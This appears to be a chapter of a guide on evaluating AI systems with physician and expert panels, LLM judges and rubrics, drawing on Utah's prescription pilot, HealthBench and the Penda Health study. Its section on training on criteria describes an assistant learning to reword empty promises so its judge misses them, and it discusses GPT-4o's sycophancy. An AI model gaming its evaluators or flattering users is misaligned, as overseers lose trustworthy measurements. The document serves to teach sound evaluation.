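On these numbers, at least one physician approves 97% of the renewals, but both approve only 85%. The best single estimate of agreement with the AI would still be 91%. The two physicians would agree with each other on 88%, which roughly fits the finding in a State of Utah presentation that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. If the second physicians were more lenient than the first, they would have objected to fewer than six. Having them review even 50 of the approved renewals, without seeing the first verdict, would help show whether six or a lower number is more accurate.

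The risk ratings on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page have a similar gap. They cover only disagreements between the AI and the physician, so they don't measure the risk of any mistake that both made.

A second opinion also does little to fix missing information. If the first physician wanted a laboratory result, that result is still missing when a second physician approves the renewal without it. The second physician usually thought the request unnecessary, so part of the problem may be that it is unclear how much a physician needs to know before renewing a given drug.

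The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses what information the AI should have. It compares the pharmacy records the system checks, which show the prescriptions a patient has filled, with a full health record, which may also contain test results, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. If a doctor stopped a drug last month, the prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data. The AI and both physicians could then agree on a renewal that all three would reject if they saw the doctor's note.

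The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients, on their first or second visit, to share their health record or book a free online appointment, and that it record why patients decline. It decided against making this compulsory because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum weakens the second reason by proposing to require laboratory results for several drugs still on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. Still, it is sensible to require extra information only where it could change the verdict. For the support assistant, this could mean fetching the payment record for every refund dispute but not for a dispute about tone.

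### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some disagreements remain after all the reviewers have seen the same information and read the rubric carefully. For example, if the assistant apologises three times in a reply about a late parcel, one reviewer may find this considerate and another may find it grovelling, and neither is mistaken.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study rating tasks in which an item can have several correct ratings. They compare two ways of asking for a verdict. A forced choice makes the reviewer pick one option, while a response set lets the reviewer mark every option that seems reasonable. The difference matters because very different opinions can produce the same forced choices. Here are two imaginary groups of 100 reviewers judging the apologetic reply:

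| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "acceptable" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Only "faulty" is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Either verdict is reasonable | 0 | 80 |
| Choose "acceptable" when forced | 60 | 60 |
| Regard "faulty" as a reasonable verdict | 40 | 80 |

In group B, the 80 undecided reviewers split evenly when they have to choose. Both groups then report 60 votes to 40, although group A is sharply divided and most of group B has no strong view. If the team's policy is to rewrite any reply that at least half of reviewers could reasonably call faulty, it should rewrite the reply in group B's case but not in group A's.

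Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal reviewers' underlying opinions, even if reviewers make no mistakes. Adding a third option, "either verdict is reasonable", solves the problem for a yes-or-no question. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it.

They also tested five LLM judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One rating option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. If that share was 30%, picking the judge that best matched the most common human label would select Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed with people on whether to block a comment 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

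If the share was 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the better choice, and some of the measures that use the spread of opinion wrongly favoured Mistral Small. The experiment shows that the choice of measure can matter a lot, but not that using the spread of opinion always leads to a better judge. A team that records which verdicts its reviewers find reasonable doesn't have to guess the share.

Whether to force a single label depends on how the team will use it. A refund is either paid or not, so someone has to decide, and a named expert can at least ensure that similar customers are treated alike. When the team is testing its automated judge on matters of taste, it can keep all the reviewers' labels and accept either verdict on a debatable reply. If it kept only the majority label, it would mark the judge wrong for matching 40 reviewers out of 100.

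Debatable answers should be included when calculating the monthly error rate. FDA warns that discarding unclear test results is likely to bias the estimate, and suggests calculating performance twice, once with the unclear results counted as positive and once as negative. If reviewers call 4% of the assistant's answers faulty and another 2% debatable, the team can report an error rate of 4% to 6%, with a sampling margin on each figure. Reading more answers would narrow the margins but not remove the two-point gap, because whether the debatable answers are faulty depends on how the shop wants its assistant to sound.

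## How do expert panels change the evaluation?

An expert panel is a group of specialists who grade outputs, settle hard cases and revise the rubric. If the panel finds a kind of fault that the existing evaluation doesn't measure, the team has to update everything built on the old rubric, including the reference labels, the LLM judge and the tests for new versions of the system.

### One finding from start to finish

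Suppose the support team asks the head of customer service, an experienced support agent, a payments specialist and a consumer lawyer to grade 300 of the month's answers, drawn at random. The rubric covers accuracy, completeness and tone. Each expert grades alone and also notes anything that would bother a customer, whether or not it's in the rubric.

Six answers contain a promise such as "A colleague will call you within 24 hours", but the ticket records show that the assistant never asked anyone to call. The judge accepted all six because nothing in them contradicts the shop's policies. When the experts compare notes, they group these answers and call the fault an "empty promise". Six in 300 is 2%, or about 2,000 answers a month, with a 95% interval from about 900 to 4,300.

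The panel adds a criterion to the rubric that fails a reply if it promises something that no person or system is due to do. It also adds examples of replies that pass and replies that fail. "You will get a tracking email" passes because the warehouse software sends one automatically.

Some of the team's reference labels are now wrong. A text search of 1,000 answers labelled in earlier months finds 180 that promise a future action. Two experts check these against the ticket records and change 24 labels from good to faulty. They also read 100 of the other 820 answers in case the search missed any.

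The judge needs the ticket records as well as the new criterion. Because 24 faulty examples are too few to develop the judge, the team searches the logs until it has 100 answers with empty promises and 100 with promises that the shop kept. hamel.dev recommends putting 10% to 20% of such examples in the judge's prompt and dividing the rest equally between tuning and a final test. The team uses 40 in the prompt, 80 for tuning and 80 for the test, with each set half faulty and half good.

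After several revisions, the judge catches 39 of the 40 empty promises in the tuning set but only 34 of the 40 in the test set. The test set figure, 85%, is fairer because the team wrote the instructions while looking at the tuning cases. Its interval runs from 71% to 93%. If the team now edits the instructions to fix the six misses, it will need new test cases.

The judge also rejects two of the 40 kept promises. If 18% of all answers make a promise, as in the reference set, the judge will flag about 1,700 empty promises and 800 kept ones each month. The team should also rerun the judge on the older reference cases, since new instructions can make it worse at spotting other faults.

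Finally, the team adds the fault to its regression tests, the stored cases it reruns after every change to the assistant. It saves 20 customer questions that led to empty promises, along with the account details, and checks how each new version replies. These tests cover only known situations, so the team still needs the monthly random sample.

### Why the criteria keep changing

The panel could not have written the new criterion in advance, because nobody had thought of the fault. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading outputs.

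In one study, nine practitioners built automated checks for a program that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, and the practitioners edited them and graded some of the outputs. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the program's outputs, they wanted to require this only of most names.

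The study was small, each session lasted about an hour, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had chosen. The models are long out of date, but the finding is about the people grading, and later practice has followed it. hamel.dev advises reading some outputs before writing a detailed rubric, because reviewers busy checking each item can miss problems the rubric doesn't cover. OpenAI says it repeatedly refines its written guides to good and bad responses in sensitive conversations, and that clinicians review the definitions.

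The team should respond differently to the two kinds of drift. Adding a criterion for empty promises makes the evaluation more complete, and the team should relabel old cases to match. Relaxing "every name" to "most names" may be a sensible correction, or it may mean that the graders have got used to a fault. A support panel that reads hundreds of grovelling apologies could come to see them as normal. To detect this, the team can slip 20 answers from earlier months into each new batch and check whether the panel's verdicts have changed.

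One of Shankar's participants twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades. A team should let graders revise earlier verdicts instead, and record when and why they did.

### Setting up a panel

An expert panel should cover the kinds of knowledge that the answers require. For their benchmark of management questions, Arnal and colleagues screened CVs, interviewed each candidate and divided the 47 experts they chose among four fields, with 10 to 14 in each. The experts graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Grading six long answers to one question took about five hours, and the whole project took more than 4,000 hours.

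A support team can't afford that, but it should still have more than one grader if it wants to know how much the results depend on one person's strictness. Suppose different experts grading the same answers would report fault rates that average 5%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. One expert's figure could easily be four points from the group's average, however many answers that expert reads. Averaging the figures from four experts reduces the likely gap to about two points, and averaging 16 reduces it to about one.

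Experts' personal standards can differ a lot. Arnal's experts judged each set of answers by a rubric, by a checklist and by ranking them. One expert's three sets of results agreed at 0.67 to 0.77 on Kendall's τ, the measure of matching order described earlier, while two experts using the same method agreed at 0.43 at most. Some of that gap is inevitable, because someone who has just given an answer high marks will probably rank it highly too.

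Experts should grade alone before discussing the answers, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. They then hold a calibration round to bring their standards closer together. Everyone grades the same 30 answers, compares verdicts and rewrites the criteria that caused disagreements. The panel repeats this with new answers until agreement stops rising. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of a criterion that leaves too much to the grader. For the support assistant, "offers a refund when appropriate" has the same weakness. "Offers a refund if the item arrived damaged and the customer reported it within 30 days" is much easier to apply consistently.

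Payment and employment can also bias a panel. Paying for each graded answer encourages reviewers to rush, and employees who helped build the assistant may be reluctant to fail it. In Utah's prescription pilot, the physicians who judged Doctronic's system worked for Doctronic. A support team can reduce the bias by including at least one person from outside the product team and by mixing in replies written by human agents, without telling the panel which are which.

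### How physicians wrote HealthBench

HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark described earlier, used a large expert panel. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 distinct criteria in total. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that others came from people deliberately trying to make models fail.

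Most criteria apply to a particular conversation, but the physicians also agreed on 34 standard criteria for critical behaviour, such as recognising an emergency. These appear in 3,671 of the examples. The best models already meet nearly all of these criteria, so they are useful for detecting a serious decline but barely distinguish between those models. In OpenAI's August 2026 results, four models scored between 94.6 and 95.5 out of 100 on this subset, but between 20 and 31 on a harder one.

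A panel must also decide how to combine the criteria. HealthBench assigns points to each one, so an answer can make up for a missing item by satisfying others. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, instead requires answers to reach a threshold. If the support team added up points, a clear, polite and complete reply that stated the wrong refund amount could still score 80%. The panel should decide that one fault of that kind is enough to reject an answer.

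Panels can build later tests on earlier ones. HealthBench Professional tests answers to clinicians' questions across 525 cases, each with its own rubric from physicians (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

### The Penda Health study

An expert panel can also measure whether an AI system helps in practice. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In early 2025 it gave about half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record during the visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge red alerts but can ignore the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't.

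Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics to work with or without the tool. The 57 with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, used the written records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know that the tool existed. They rated four parts of each visit on a five-point scale, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

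These results cover the last seven weeks, after Penda had started coaching clinicians to act on the alerts. The error rates are approximate, worked out from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
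| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

That amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Adjusting for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients barely changed these two results, but the reduction in history-taking errors shrank to 25.3%.

The physicians often disagreed, even though three investigators had prepared agreed examples of every score and the panel had training by video call and regular question sessions. When two physicians rated the same visit, kappa on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29. The disagreement probably doesn't explain the improvement. If the ratings were equally noisy in both groups, the noise would shrink the measured difference. But it makes the absolute rates doubtful, and the 57% for treatment may partly reflect strict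 raters.

A more serious limitation is that the panel judged visits only from their records. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes typically ran to 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same visit look better, which may help explain why history-taking improved most. When called eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the patients seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

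The benefit also depended on coaching. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from zero. Visits were longer with the tool, lasting a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

OpenAI made the model, funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis, and many of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Keeping the panel unaware of the tool protected the ratings from these ties, but the ties could still have influenced the choice of what to measure and how to present it.

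### When the judge learns one panel's habits

A judge that matches its panel closely may have learned the panel's preferences along with its expertise. If the support panel dislikes exclamation marks, the judge may reject cheerful replies that most customers would welcome.

Local knowledge raises the same problem. The clinicians in Nairobi asked for advice that better reflected Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs. Nearly three-quarters of the physicians who rated their visits came from other countries. Korom and colleagues told the raters what resources the clinics had, but some may still have marked reasonable local practice as an error. HealthBench does not cover China's clinical guidelines, according to *ClinConsensus*, so a judge built on its criteria could miss faults that a Chinese physician would notice.

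The support team can test for this by asking two outside experts to grade 100 of the held-back answers. Suppose the outsiders agree with the panel on 90 answers, the judge agrees with the panel on 94, and the judge agrees with the outsiders on only 86. The judge is closer to the panel than other qualified people are, so the team should look at the answers where the judge and panel agree but the outsiders don't. Gaps this size could be due to chance in a sample of 100, so the individual cases matter more than the totals.

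### Comparing scores across rubric versions

When a rubric changes, the fault rate can rise although the assistant hasn't got any worse. Suppose reviewers read 456 random answers each month, and the team adds the criterion on empty promises between the two months. If it has both samples graded under both rubrics, it might get these fault rates:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's answers | 5.0% | 7.0% |
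| This month's answers | 4.6% | 6.1% |

Under either rubric, the assistant's rate fell slightly from last month to this month, by an amount well within the margin of error. A dashboard that showed last month's 5.0% followed by this month's 6.1% would make it look as if the assistant got worse.

Regrading the same answers is also the most precise way to measure the effect of the new rubric. Nine of last month's answers changed from good to faulty, a change of 2.0 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.7. If the team graded one sample under the old rubric and a separate sample of the same size under the new one, the margin would be about ±3 points, and the team might not detect the effect.

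The scoring method can affect how much a model appears to improve. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card (a public report on a model's tests) for an August update to ChatGPT, uses HealthBench scores adjusted for length. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. From GPT-5.5 Instant to the new GPT-5.6 Sol, the raw score rose by 1.2 points (50.9 to 52.1) and the adjusted score by 3.6 (51.4 to 55.0). Comparing the old raw score with the new adjusted one would give a gain of 4.1 points, which is wrong under either method.

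OpenAI also publishes both versions for the older models, so readers can make a fair comparison. It warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test sets change. A support team should store the rubric version with every verdict and keep the original outputs so it can regrade them.

### Training on the criteria

A panel's criteria become less useful as a measure once developers train the system to satisfy them, because the system may learn only what the scoring rewards instead of the behaviour the panel wanted. For example, if developers train the support assistant against the judge that detects empty promises, the assistant might replace "A colleague will call you" with "You can expect to hear from us", wording that is new to the judge.

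OpenAI's work on mental health illustrates the difficulty. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company describes how more than 170 clinicians helped with its research, for example by writing ideal responses and rating models' answers. It used its written guides to good and bad behaviour both to teach the model and to track its performance. Psychiatrists and psychologists also graded more than 1,800 responses. Both the clinicians and the automated tests found fewer unwanted responses after the update:

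| Kind of conversation | Reduction found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Reduction in automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 94% |

The two columns use different baselines and different conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had learned to satisfy the tests. Clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses, and such noise shrinks a measured improvement. But one would expect this pattern if training on the guides raised the automated scores more than the real quality, and the clinicians' lower figures are safer to rely on.

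The Penda study raises a similar concern, because GPT-4.1 found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors when it rated the visits, while physicians found 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be due to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their records to satisfy one OpenAI model before another OpenAI model graded the visits.

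The remedy is to keep some of the evaluation out of training. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The support team can reserve some cases that developers never see, and have the panel grade a fresh random sample without using the judge.

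### After OpenAI overrode its testers

A panel's warning changes nothing if the people in charge can ignore it without giving a reason. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o although some expert testers felt that something was off. The release led OpenAI to promise publicly that it would block releases over behaviour problems, test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and explain each update's known limitations.

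Later documents show that OpenAI kept part of this. Three months afterwards, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy test on which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the trials are better evidence than the fixed test, though they are not fully independent of it if the same scoring method produced both results.

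In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) links this work to a gap in benchmarks that OpenAI had acknowledged when it launched GPT-5. OpenAI later described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and the August 2026 system card includes results from such tests. However, that card's sections on safety, robustness, health and hallucinations contain no separate sycophancy score.

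The August 2026 update also tested OpenAI's promise to block releases over problems, including those found by indirect measurements. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway because trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. The company said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

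That may have been a reasonable decision. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI published the bad result, as it had promised to do with known limitations. But such problems are hard to detect in a live trial. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If 5% of the replies to those messages were unsatisfactory, detecting a doubling to 10% would take about 474 replies per group, as in the earlier weekly comparison. Finding that many would require nearly a million messages per group. OpenAI has enough users for that, but it gives no sample size for the trial.

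Test scores don't record how OpenAI decides to release a model, so they can't show whether testers' unease now carries more weight there. A support team can make the weight of its own panel's objections visible by agreeing on a rule beforehand. For example, if two panel members object to an update, the team could delay it for two days while they look for specific examples, and a manager who releases it anyway would have to write down why. The team should log every objection and what happened next, including when the update turned out to be fine. After a year or two, the team would begin to see how often the panel's hunches are right.
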